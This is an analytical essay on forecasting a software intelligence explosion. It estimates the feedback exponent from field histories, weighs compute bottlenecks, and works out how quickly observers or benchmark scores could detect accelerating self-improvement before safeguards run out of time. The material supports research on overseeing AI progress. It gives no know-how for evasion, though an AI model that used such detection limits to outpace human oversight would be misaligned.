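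titotal also objected that the starting level makes no difference. With the same doubling time and ratio, a system that could manage only nanosecond tasks today would reach an infinite time horizon on the same date as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the same formula for the date, but argues that anyone who lowers the starting level should also lengthen the current doubling time. The growth law in the previous section supports this reply, since a lower A means slower growth. The missing uncertainty is the more serious criticism, as the forecasters' own numbers show:

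| Where the ratio comes from | Ratio | Months to infinity, if the first doubling takes 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive comparison of hour-long and week-long tasks | 0.93 | 64 |
| Median for the newer model | 0.92 | 56 |
| The *AI 2027* model | 0.90 | 45 |
| Caption of a graph published with *AI 2027* | 0.85 | 30 |
| Intuitive comparison of week-long and year-long tasks | 0.70 | 15 |

All five ratios come from people working on the same forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, made the two intuitive comparisons without first checking what they implied for the ratio, and they alone give dates four years apart. (The newer model applies its ratio to the computing power and algorithmic progress needed for each doubling, so the conversion to months assumes that these inputs grow steadily.)

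Data on past progress may not settle the matter either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's data. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of only a few months.

Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the ratio. Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters and leaves the ratio out. It starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year, and automation approaches but never reaches 100 per cent. The model's median date for 99 per cent automation of AI research is late 2032, and raising β to 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, delays it only to 2034. That date varies much less than a blow-up date, but it estimates when AI systems will do nearly all the research, not how long the acceleration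 can last afterwards.

Some of the AI Futures Project's simulations reach superintelligence within months of full automation. In the fastest cases, AI systems get better at choosing experiments faster than useful experiments get harder to find. In other simulations, progress speeds up at first, then slows until more computing power arrives. The simulations fall on both sides of the line between acceleration and slowdown, and close to that line the time to superintelligence can be arbitrarily long.

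### When the feedback may be close to zero

Suppose a forecaster knows the current growth rate, g, but not ε. On a smooth curve the time to blow-up is 1/(εg), so the wait exceeds t whenever ε is positive but smaller than 1/(gt). If t doubles, this interval becomes half as wide. Provided that the forecaster gives values of ε just above zero some weight, and spreads that weight smoothly, the probability of landing in the interval also halves. For long waits, then,

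P(wait > t) ≈ C/t

Li and colleagues prove this both for the smooth curve and for progress that arrives in random jumps. The constant C is the same in both cases and equals the probability density of ε at zero, divided by g and by the probability that ε is positive. The formula covers only positive ε, so a blow-up is certain in every case it covers.

The average wait is still infinite. It equals the area under the curve of P(wait > t), and the part of that area between t and 2t is about C ln 2 however large t is. The interval from 1,000 to 2,000 years adds about as much to the average as the interval from 10 to 20, and there are infinitely many such intervals.

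Li and colleagues illustrate the result with a log-normal distribution for r, the returns to research effort, matched to one published interval. They set β to 1.01 and the initial growth rate to one doubling per 4.5 months, which gives a 0.743 probability that r exceeds 1. If r does exceed 1, the median wait from the start of full automation is 17.3 months, and the wait has a 15 per cent chance of exceeding five years and a 7.4 per cent chance of exceeding ten. C is 8.67 months, so the simple formula gives 7.2 per cent for ten years, already close to the exact 7.4 per cent. They stress that the distribution is illustrative and is not a forecast of AI development.

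Luck in the timing of discoveries affects the wait much less than not knowing ε does. If ε is known to be 0.39 and progress arrives in jumps that each double A, the mean wait in their model is 19.0 months, and 90 per cent of waits fall between 9.7 and 31.9 months. The probability of very long waits falls exponentially with their length, so this mean is finite, and the infinite mean comes entirely from not knowing ε.

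Averaging many simulated waits still gives a finite number, but that number depends on the few largest waits or on the longest wait the simulation allows. In Li and colleagues' illustration, each tenfold increase in that limit adds about 20 months to the average. Excluding values of ε below a small positive minimum also makes the mean finite, but the result then depends largely on the minimum chosen.

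A median avoids this because it depends only on how many waits fall on each side of it. Roe and Baker noted an equivalent property for warming, where half the probability lies on each side of the value given by the central feedback estimate, however wide the spread. Quantiles can also include the cases with no blow-up by treating them as infinite waits. Under the same distribution for r, there is a 10 per cent chance of a blow-up within 7.4 months, a 25 per cent chance within 12 months and a 50 per cent chance within 27 months. The 75 per cent point is "never", because the probability that r exceeds 1 is only 0.743. The median is 17 months if r exceeds 1 and 27 months overall, and a forecast should state which it gives.

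The infinite mean also depends on using the blow-up date as the endpoint. A thousandfold improvement takes 44.8 months if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months. Any positive ε shortens that wait, so the average wait over positive values of ε is below 44.8 months.

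## What values the feedback could have

The feedback exponent ε equals λ − β, the exponent on research labour minus the one for ideas getting harder to find. Nobody can measure either for fully automated research before it exists, so forecasters estimate them from human research. They collect data on a field's output and the effort behind it, then fit the growth law's exponents to both.

### Fitting the growth law to a field's history

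Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare several ways of doing this. The simplest uses only two growth rates. Under the growth law, the pace of progress holds steady when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A. It follows that

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

For example, productivity in the American economy grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent, which makes r about 0.27.

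This shortcut fails if the pace of progress has not settled. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has an unusually detailed development record. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress by how much less computing each new version needs to play equally well, and its research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives r = 2.4. Fitting the whole law to 255 measurements gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut's estimate is higher because it assumes the fast growth in efficiency could last. Under the fitted exponents, testing grew far too slowly to sustain that pace, and progress should have been slowing by about 17 per cent a year.

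Stockfish is the only software project in the survey with enough data to estimate the two exponents separately. The chess fit also gives λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so ε is −0.08, and progress on the project would narrowly fail to accelerate if it were fully automated. But r is little more than one standard error below 1, and improving a chess program may be a poor guide to improving AI in general.

In most fields, the data cannot separate λ from β. If output and effort both grow exponentially, every year gives the same information, the ratio of their growth rates. In the American productivity figures, the correlation between output and effort is 0.974, so nearly seventy annual observations are worth only about three for telling the exponents apart. The best fit is λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. The data can't rule out λ = 0, which would mean the measured research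 had no effect. A forecaster who wants only r can accept this, but calculating ε requires the difference between the two exponents.

### Estimates for AI research

For most areas of AI research, the only available measure of software progress is an average rate. One number can't determine two exponents, so Erdil and colleagues start from a broad prior, a distribution of their beliefs before seeing the data, and give more weight to the combinations of exponents that would have produced the observed progress. They measure effort by counting the distinct authors who published in the field, according to OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

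In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025), Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to three subfields. They counted papers instead of authors and added language models. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

| Field | Erdil and colleagues: median r and 90% interval | Ho and Whitfill: 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
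| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 0.727 to 2.094 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 0.380 to 2.708 |
| Language models | not estimated | 1.069 to 3.212 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | not estimated |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | not estimated |

Language models are the most relevant field and the only AI subfield in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. If r has a log-normal distribution with that interval, the probability that it exceeds 1 is about 97 per cent. The computer-vision interval in the same column gives 74 per cent, which is the probability in Li and colleagues' illustration of long waits.

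These probabilities cover only the uncertainty inside the model. Erdil and colleagues' medians for the two AI subfields are close to the simple ratios of growth rates, which are 1.45 for computer vision and 1.66 for reinforcement learning. These estimates of r therefore share the weakness that the chess data exposed, in that they are too high if software progress was slowing over the period and too low if it was speeding up.

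The separate exponents are much less certain. For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.1 for β. With r fixed at 1.44, that range of β alone would allow any ε between 0.1 and 1.8. The median of β is 0.985, close to the prior's median of 1. The ε of 0.39 that Chan and colleagues obtain from Ho and Whitfill's averages therefore probably reflects the prior about as much as the data. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic and hope only that the ratio is reasonably accurate.

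Subtracting one median from another can even give the wrong sign. In linear programming, the median λ is 1.26 and the median β is 1.29, which suggests a slowdown, but the median r is 1.08, which suggests acceleration.

Readers of the early estimates disagreed about how much to conclude from them. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) thought the evidence suggested that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI systems do the research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) say the same survey by Erdil and colleagues found an explosion possible, but on imperfect and mixed evidence. Researchers agree more about β. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite both the survey and Eth and Davidson for the finding that software progress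 does not accelerate by itself while the number of researchers stays fixed, so any acceleration has to come from the growing AI workforce.

### Which way the errors point

Counts of authors and papers leave out computing power, which has also grown and probably caused some of the progress. This makes r too high if computing power grew faster than the input counted. Ho and Whitfill provide numbers to check this from OpenAI's records since late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. In natural logarithms, these rates are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.3. Ho and Whitfill give computing a weight of about two thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, so total effort grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15, and r falls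 to 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. Chips also became cheaper, so computing power grew faster than spending on it, and the true r should be lower still.

Research outside the measured group has the opposite effect. Language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, and that idea drew heavily on work in computer vision. OpenAI also benefits from papers by academics it does not employ. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so a measure that included both would show slower growth in effort and a higher r. Erdil and colleagues point out that defining a young field narrowly causes a similar error, because its head count starts from almost nothing and grows very quickly. It is unclear how much outside research matters, because ideas from outside the leading companies may seldom work at the scale of their models.

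The choice of output measure matters even more. Many estimates of software progress cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They leave out post-training, which includes the methods behind reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates that efficiency grows threefold a year for pretraining and either 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole process. If research effort triples each year, as they assume, these growth rates imply r = 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 respectively. Leaving out post-training therefore makes r too low, perhaps by half.

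Some of the measured efficiency gains may depend on growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms help only in ever larger runs, progress would fade once the supply of chips stopped growing, and historical data would overstate r for a loop that runs on fixed hardware. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their employers were paying for large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make small runs more efficient.

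The remaining problem is the size of η, the exponent in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that converts training efficiency into research labour. The calculation that gives ε = 0.39 assumes η = 1. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate η, but two of their inputs imply a range. Doubling training efficiency should add about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. Each point is equivalent to running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of a model. Doubling training efficiency is therefore equivalent to having two to four times as many researchers, which puts η between 1 and 2. Davidson and Houlden's conversion of training efficiency into parallel researchers implies a value at the top of that range. The range combines results from two separate studies of different tasks and model generations, so it is weak evidence, but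 it suggests that η = 1 is more likely too low than too high.

### Whether experiments limit the loop

The most serious objection to a positive ε is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million automated researchers with today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

The growth law depends on how easily labour can replace computing power in research, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing to labour by σ per cent. If σ is above 1, careful thought can largely make up for missing experiments. If σ is 0, each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, so adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

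Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips in each case. In the notation used here, it is:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu call "fairly implausible".

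One estimate of σ uses wages, staff numbers, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Computing became much cheaper relative to labour over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so computing and labour look like good substitutes.

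Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and supposed that researchers may need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest current models, rather than a certain amount of computing. Training runs have grown so quickly that the cost of an experiment at that scale has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimate σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would rule out a software-only explosion for any positive β.

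The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions. If raw computing were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate. It changed the estimate drastically, which counts against the optimistic version. But the pessimistic version relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI divided its computing between research and training in a ratio of one to three in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that the result "could be badly wrong" because this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and that number is one of the two inputs whose substitution they want to measure. Even the 2024 ratio is uncertain, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments that year and only 10 per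 cent to final training runs.

One of several replies to the objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs as well as increasing the number of researchers, so both inputs grow together and λ > β is enough for any σ. This works if the experiments stay the same size. If they must keep up with the largest models, the reply fails, because better software then increases the power of the final training run and of the experiments in the same proportion, and the number of experiments stays the same.

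A better reply is that researchers can learn to predict large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small experiments already works in some cases, and that more research could improve it. Whitfill and Wu treat the benefit of extrapolation as a constant, which leaves their conditions unchanged. If automated researchers kept improving extrapolation, they would in effect get more experiments from the same chips.

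The objection can also be correct without mattering much in practice. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a version of the model equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which unlimited superhuman labour could speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would still compress a year of progress into twelve days. But the limit assumes equal weights on labour and computing. At the same σ, it drops to about eightfold if computing has a weight of two thirds. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, it is twofold. For any σ below 1, ε also falls as the workforce outgrows the supply of experiments.

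Ho and Whitfill take σ = 1 as a middle case. With computing's weight at two thirds, the quantity that must exceed 1 is a third of r. Their central estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the interval for language models falls to 0.36–1.07. This is the largest of the corrections that have been quantified.

### How close current systems are

All of these estimates concern full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's mixture of people and AI already has a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that would continue without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

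- the returns to research effort, r
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72

They set r to 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last number at 6.5 from the relation between training compute and index scores, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research productivity per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

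The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. This makes the product of the three numbers about 0.56.

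Even that is probably too high for the period as a whole, since people tend to overestimate such gains and engineering is only part of research. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same range. But the threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency really improves tenfold a year while research effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

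An average over 16 points also hides any trend. Cunningham and colleagues think each point adds more than the one before, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who made the estimate call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

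An experiment by METR, however, suggests that adding more AI labour of the current quality brings rapidly diminishing returns. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost with that of human contributors, who needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run.

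### A range for ε

The table combines the two largest uncertainties about full automation, the role of computing and the value of a more capable model. It uses r = 1.39, the ratio of Chan and colleagues' exponents, and training efficiency as the measure of A. Where experiments matter, computing has a weight of two thirds and σ is 1.

| Do experiments limit progress? | Researchers gained when A doubles | ε if λ = 1 | ε if λ = 0.6 |
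|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 times as many | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| No | 4 times as many | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Yes | 2 times as many | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| Yes | 4 times as many | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Changing r has less effect than changing either of these. In the top row with λ = 1, raising r from 0.96 to 1.9 raises ε from −0.04 to 0.47.

A defensible range for ε is about −0.4 to 0.8. Values further out generally require λ close to 1, which means that extra researchers hardly ever duplicate each other's work. That seems unlikely, since λ is 0.39 in the chess data, and Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies that finds fairly strong diminishing returns from adding researchers. Some values in the range lead to a blow-up a few months after the first shortened doubling, while others lead to no blow-up. The value of 0.39 lies inside the range, but there is no particular reason to treat it as the central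 value.

The most useful measurement would be how much faster software improves when a company adds research labour but no computing for experiments. In the table, that determines whether ε is positive or negative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, and that using AI labour instead of people would make this cheaper. If λ is 1 and experiments are no obstacle, doubling the labour doubles the pace. If computing has a weight of two thirds, the pace rises by only 26 per cent. With λ at 0.6, the gains in these two cases are 52 and 15 per cent. The test should also include ten or a hundred times as much AI labour, because a shortage of experiments may not appear after a single doubling.

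A cheaper option is for companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. There is almost no public data on the last of these. If a company spends its money efficiently, the fraction it spends on each input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 per cent. These fractions would show how much computing matters at the current mix of inputs, but not how much it would matter after the AI workforce had grown a hundredfold.

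## Telling a shortened doubling from noise

Someone who cannot estimate ε in advance can still watch whether doublings get shorter. But doublings vary in length even when the underlying pace has not changed, because discoveries come early or late by luck. A ten-month doubling after a twelve-month one may mean a feedback loop has started, or only that one good idea came two months early. How much it proves depends mainly on how many separate improvements went into each doubling.

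Li and colleagues build this luck into the growth law. In their model, A stays level until an improvement arrives and then jumps by a fixed percentage. The chance that an improvement arrives on a given day is proportional to A^ε and doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited. Each improvement therefore shortens the average wait for the next one by a constant factor. Luck affects when the blow-up happens in this model, but whether it happens still depends only on whether r exceeds 1.

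### One breakthrough per doubling

Suppose first that every doubling comes from a single breakthrough, so luck in the timing doesn't average out. If doublings take 4.5 months on average, about one in five takes less than a month and about one in ten takes more than ten months.

Under steady growth, the second of two doublings has a 50 per cent chance of being shorter than the first. If growth is accelerating with ε = 0.39, the second takes on average q = 0.763 times as long as the first, and the chance that it is shorter is 1/(1 + q), or 57 per cent. A shorter second doubling is therefore only 1.13 times as likely under acceleration as under steady growth. A forecaster who gave the two hypotheses even odds before seeing one should then put 53 per cent on acceleration.

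The size of the drop in doubling time does little to distinguish acceleration from noise. In this model, the ratio of the two lengths favours acceleration by at most 1/q to 1, which is 1.31 to 1, however short the second doubling is. A ratio of 10/12 favours it by 1.006 to 1.

A run of shortenings is better evidence of acceleration, but it is still weak. Four doublings, each shorter than the last, occur 4.2 per cent of the time under steady growth and 8.7 per cent under acceleration. An observer who required such a run in the first four doublings would miss more than nine out of ten real accelerations.

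The formula R = d1²/(d0 − d1) can also give alarming results when growth isn't accelerating. If growth is steady on average and each doubling comes from one breakthrough, the formula gives a finite remaining time in half of cases. In a quarter of cases, it puts the blow-up less than half the latest doubling time away.

### How many improvements it takes

Luck affects the length of a doubling less when the doubling consists of many improvements. With m improvements in a doubling, the standard deviation of its length is about 1/√m of the average. If each improvement is 1 per cent, a doubling takes 70 of them and the standard deviation is 12 per cent. When q is 0.763, two doublings can rule out steady growth only if the standard deviation is no more than about 11 per cent, so luck alone makes the test fail, even if the observer measures A perfectly.

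Whole doublings are a crude summary, and an observer who uses the arrival time of every improvement can do better. To work out how much better, Li and colleagues consider an observer who must decide whether the average wait between improvements stays the same or shrinks by a known factor after each one. The observer records the first n waits and then decides once. They calculate how large n must be for the chance of a wrong decision to be at most 5 per cent, whichever hypothesis is true.

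The acceleration per improvement, ℓ, is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate that each improvement causes. It equals ε times the logarithm of the factor by which the improvement multiplies A. If each improvement raises A by 1 per cent and ε = 0.39, ℓ is about 0.0039.

The first few waits are almost useless, because the two hypotheses hardly differ yet. After k improvements, the arrival rates differ by a proportion of about kℓ. The standard deviation of a wait equals its average in this model, so the next wait separates the hypotheses by about kℓ standard deviations. Separations from independent observations combine through their squares, and the sum of the squares over n waits is

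ℓ² × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ ℓ²n³/3

For 5 per cent error in each direction, the hypotheses must be 2 × 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations apart. Setting ℓ²n³/3 equal to 3.29² gives

n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

In an accelerating process, later waits provide more evidence, so halving ℓ raises the number of improvements needed by only 59 per cent. If all waits were equally informative, as they would be after a single jump to a new steady pace, the evidence would grow only in proportion to n, and the number needed would scale as ℓ⁻². Improvements half as large arrive about twice as often, so halving ℓ brings the decision sooner.

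The table gives the exact results for ε = 0.39 and an initial growth rate of one doubling per 4.5 months. The growth in A follows from the size and number of improvements.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months to the decision | Growth in A by then | Average months left | Months left, 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 3.6 times | 10.07 | 9.36 to 10.82 |
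| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 17 times | 5.56 | 4.40 to 6.88 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 512 times | 1.67 | 0.85 to 2.80 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 100,000 times | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.64 |

In the first row, the observer learns of the acceleration when progress is about 1.7 times as fast as at the start, with most of the time still left. In the third row, progress is already 11 times as fast by then. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that a tenfold speed-up would take 17 months, and in this case it would be over before the observer could be confident it had begun.

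The formula also shows when an observer can tell a single shortened doubling from noise. With m improvements per doubling and ε = 0.39, the decision takes about 7.6/∛m doublings. The observer would need about 440 improvements in the first doubling, each of roughly 0.16 per cent, to decide by the end of it. With 55 improvements per doubling, the decision takes about two doublings.

Weaker feedback takes longer to detect but leaves more time afterwards. If ε is 0.1 and each improvement is 1 per cent, the formula puts the decision after about 320 improvements and 18 months, with some 47 months left. The observer has the least time left after detection when feedback is strong and progress comes in large steps.

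Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research. Li and colleagues treat the size of an improvement as a free parameter that doesn't correspond directly to anything observed, and what counts as one improvement is partly a matter of definition. Companies make many small changes to their training methods, but the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 looks more like a single large step. If progress is a mixture of small changes and large steps, the first row is too optimistic.

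### Favourable assumptions

All four rows are best cases, because the test assumes the observer knows things that nobody knows, such as the average wait before the acceleration. If the observer has to infer that average from the same record, the test may need 1.59 times as many improvements, according to a calculation that Li and colleagues give without a full proof. That would leave about seven and a half months instead of ten with 1 per cent improvements, and about two weeks with doubling-sized ones.

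The observer also knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Someone who knows only that ε might be positive cannot say in advance how many improvements would be enough to detect it, because for any number, a small enough ε would make the record look steady. To make the test usable, its designer must choose the weakest acceleration worth detecting.

The test also assumes that acceleration either begins with the first recorded wait or never begins. A real loop would start at an unknown point in a long record, and people would check the record repeatedly. Ten independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one. Successive checks of a growing record share most of their data, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5 per cent. The table does not allow for this higher chance of a false alarm.

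Finally, the observer sees every improvement at the moment it arrives. Li and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Even with the documents public, the count of new ideas depends on how one groups the manuscripts and how long one waits for errors to surface. Improvements inside AI companies are harder to count, since outsiders mostly see finished models.

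Better statistics cannot help an observer who has only the arrival times, because the test already uses all the information in those times. Other kinds of data might help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that companies report what share of research contributions AI systems make and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving, so that governments can detect an explosion early.

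*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives another reason to measure the loop directly, because the slope of a benchmark score cannot by itself show whether the loop is amplifying its own gains. The paper's threshold resembles the one that Cunningham and colleagues use. Gains amplify themselves when the feedback is stronger than the rate at which progress gets harder. Just above that threshold they amplify very slowly, so the loop can be self-amplifying well before anyone can see an acceleration. More money or computing power can also speed up progress without taking the loop past the threshold.

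### How luck spreads the time left

Even if an observer knows that growth is accelerating and knows every parameter exactly, the date of the blow-up is still uncertain. That uncertainty does not shrink as a share of the time left.

In the random-arrival model, infinitely many improvements always remain, however close the end is. If each one doubles A, the average wait for the next is always about 24 per cent of the average time left. Each improvement speeds up everything after it by the same factor, so what remains is a scaled-down copy of the whole process, with the same random variation relative to its average length.

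For doubling-sized improvements and ε = 0.39, the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles of the remaining time are 2.148 and 7.098 times the current average doubling time. That is 9.7 to 31.9 months when doublings average 4.5 months, as given earlier, and 2.1 to 7.1 months when they average one month. The second range is narrower in months, but its upper end is still 3.3 times its lower end.

The length of the last doubling can also differ from the current average. A doubling that took one month could have occurred by chance in a process that averages three months. The quantiles therefore understate the uncertainty of anyone who knows only the measured lengths.

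In a correct forecast, the expected time left stays the same until a breakthrough arrives, so the forecast date slips by one day each day. A breakthrough immediately cuts the expected time left by 24 per cent, which at the start of the worked example would be from 19.0 months to 14.5. A forecast date that recedes for several months is therefore no evidence against the model.

The lower quantile matters most for planning. For a 95 per cent chance of finishing the twelve-month safeguard in time, the work must begin while doublings still average at least 12/2.148, or 5.6 months, rather than the 2.8 months calculated without allowing for chance. In the worked example, doublings average 4.5 months at the outset, so the work would have to begin before full automation. If it begins at full automation, there is a 14 per cent chance that the blow-up comes first.

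Smaller improvements narrow the spread. From the same start, the 5 to 95 per cent range is 15.5 to 17.9 months with 1 per cent improvements, 13.4 to 21.0 months with 10 per cent improvements, and 6.9 to 57.0 months with tenfold improvements.

Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average time to the blow-up and a given current arrival rate, any variation in the size of improvements widens the spread of possible times. When every improvement is the size of a doubling, the standard deviation is 37 per cent of the average time. In one distribution they study, with many small improvements and a few very large ones, it would be 49 per cent. These figures cover only luck, and uncertainty about ε adds the far longer tail of possible waits described earlier.

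### Looking for acceleration in benchmark scores

Outsiders have benchmark scores instead of a list of improvements. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested whether such scores could reveal an acceleration soon after it began. Their method gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then chooses the values that best fit the benchmark results. A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. This puts models and benchmarks from different years on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a rescaled version of it.

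No one has a record of a known intelligence explosion to test this on, so Ho and colleagues simulated one:

1. They generated models whose capability rose in a straight line at about the historical rate, then rose faster from a chosen date. In their example settings, there were 600 models over ten years.
2. They generated 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty and gave each model results on a random quarter of them, with noise in both capability and difficulty. They discarded scores close to 0 or 100 per cent.
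3. They estimated the capabilities from these results alone and fitted a line with one bend to the best models. The fit also had to find the date of the bend.
4. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

With a moderate amount of noise, the method found a twofold acceleration within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Larger accelerations were only slightly easier to find.

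Two to three months is much quicker than anything in Li and colleagues' table, but the two exercises differ in important ways, including their rates of false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their method gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise a forecaster's probability of acceleration from 10 per cent to only about 23 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for a test with 5 per cent error in each direction. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a prompt for further investigation, and suggest that techniques designed for repeated testing might do better.

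The simulated acceleration is also easier to spot than a feedback loop. Capability scores rise roughly with the logarithm of A, so a line that becomes twice as steep represents a doubling time that suddenly halves and then stays constant. A research loop would start gradually and keep accelerating. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, acknowledges in its summary *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real accelerations may be more continuous and calls for methods that look for them directly.

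A rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. Ho and colleagues find that capability scores rise by 0.55 units a year, of which better algorithms contribute about 0.3 and growing computing power most of the rest. If computing power keeps growing as before, software progress must become 2.8 times as fast for the score to rise twice as fast. On the smooth curve with ε = 0.39, about six of the original 16.65 months are then left. If detection takes another two to three months, three or four remain. The contribution of algorithms could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the time left after detection could be anywhere from almost nothing to about five months.

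### When the measuring scale is uncertain

The simulations assume that capability has one well-defined scale. METR's time horizon shows how uncertain a single real measurement can be. *How to game the METR plot* cites METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for the late-2025 model Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of three and a half doublings. Some of the error probably comes from the choice of tasks and affects neighbouring models in the same way, so the differences between models should be more certain than their levels. They would have to be much more certain to detect a 24 per cent change in the length of one doubling.

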